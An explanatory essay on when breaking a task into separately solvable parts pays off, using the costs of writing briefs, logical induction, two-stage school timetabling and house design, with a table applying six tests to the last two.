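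Suppose an eight-hour job splits into eight one-hour parts. The asker needs 20 minutes to write each brief and 10 minutes to fit in each answer, and each worker needs 15 minutes to read the brief. The job now takes 14 hours of work instead of eight. If the asker writes all the briefs before the workers start in parallel, the job is finished in five and a quarter hours. The split makes sense if the job is urgent, but not if labour is expensive. In factored cognition, labour is supposed to be cheap, but an asker with only 15 minutes couldn't write even one of these briefs.

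Repeated work is easy to overlook because it can come from a very clean split. If a pizza chain wants an ordering app for both iPhones and Android phones, two teams can write the two versions with hardly any contact. But both teams will solve the same design problems, which one team could have solved for both.

A split can also be useful when the answers don't fit together. In a discussion of how to divide up AI alignment, one researcher argued that each subproblem should involve only one or a few components of the system, so that a team could solve it without creating problems for other teams. Another replied with the example of logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. Its main inventor, Scott Garrabrant, began with a list of properties it should have. He found methods with single properties, then methods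 with several, and finally one with all of them. The finished method has no separate parts that correspond to the properties.

Such a problem would fail most of the tests, because a method with one property can't simply be joined to a method with another. Working on the properties separately still helped, since each partial success suggested ideas for the next. Different workers could have found the early methods separately, but the last step required someone who understood many of them at once to study them together and invent a new one. The researcher who gave the example agreed that a split with clean parts is better when one exists.

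### A school timetable and a house

A school timetable has a clearer structure than a house. It can be split into two stages, first choosing a time for every lesson and then assigning the rooms. This works better than the most obvious split, which gives each worker the timetable of one class. Classes share teachers, so moving one class's mathematics lesson may force another class to move its own. Sørensen and Dahms (2013) used a two-stage method for Danish schools in *A Two-Stage Decomposition of High School Timetabling applied to cases in Denmark*.

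If each lesson can use any suitable room, the room assignments for one hour don't affect those for another, so a week of 30 teaching hours splits into 30 separate room-assignment problems. If lessons should stay in the same room all week, the assignments for different hours depend on each other.

The two stages still have to exchange some information. For instance, the first stage may put three chemistry lessons in the same hour when the school has only two laboratories. *Benders' Decomposition for Curriculum-Based Course Timetabling* (Bagger, Sørensen and Stidsen) handles such conflicts in university timetables by adding constraints that connect the times to the rooms. In the chemistry example, a one-line constraint would allow at most two of those lessons at once.

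The table applies the six tests to both problems. A verdict marked "inferred" comes from reasoning about the task, not from a published result.

| Test | Timetable, split into times and rooms | House, split into components |
|---|---|---|
| Change one answer | Moving a lesson may move several others, but changing a room affects only that hour (inferred) | Changing the floor plan affects the structure, heating and plumbing (inferred) |
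| Write the briefs | Short for one hour's rooms, long for the times (inferred) | The heating brief needs the floor plan, walls and windows (inferred) |
| Look for a local check | Anyone can see a room clash within an hour (inferred) | Engineers can check the heating (inferred), but the whole house has no definite test (Simon) |
| Fix shared decisions | Once the times are fixed, the rooms separate by hour (inferred) | Early decisions on matters such as style coordinate the parts (Simon) |
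| Watch for rework | Added constraints carry room conflicts back to the times (Bagger and colleagues) | Later decisions may undo earlier ones (Simon) |
| Try a handoff | Probably a small loss, since the draft and the rules contain nearly everything (inferred) | Probably a larger loss, since drawings leave out the reasons for decisions (inferred) |

The rooms split well, but choosing the times remains one large, tightly connected problem. Even when a problem splits cleanly, solving it in parts may not be the best method. *Comparing Solution Approaches for a Complete Model of High School Timetabling* tested a whole model, a two-stage version and a heuristic on 100 real sets of school data. The heuristic gave better results than the other two, which are both NP-hard.

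The house design is harder to split, mainly because the architect keeps discovering new requirements. Simon's example assumes an architect who wants to create something new. An architect who starts from a standard design already knows most of the ways its parts interact, and could delegate the heating, plumbing and wiring with much less risk.
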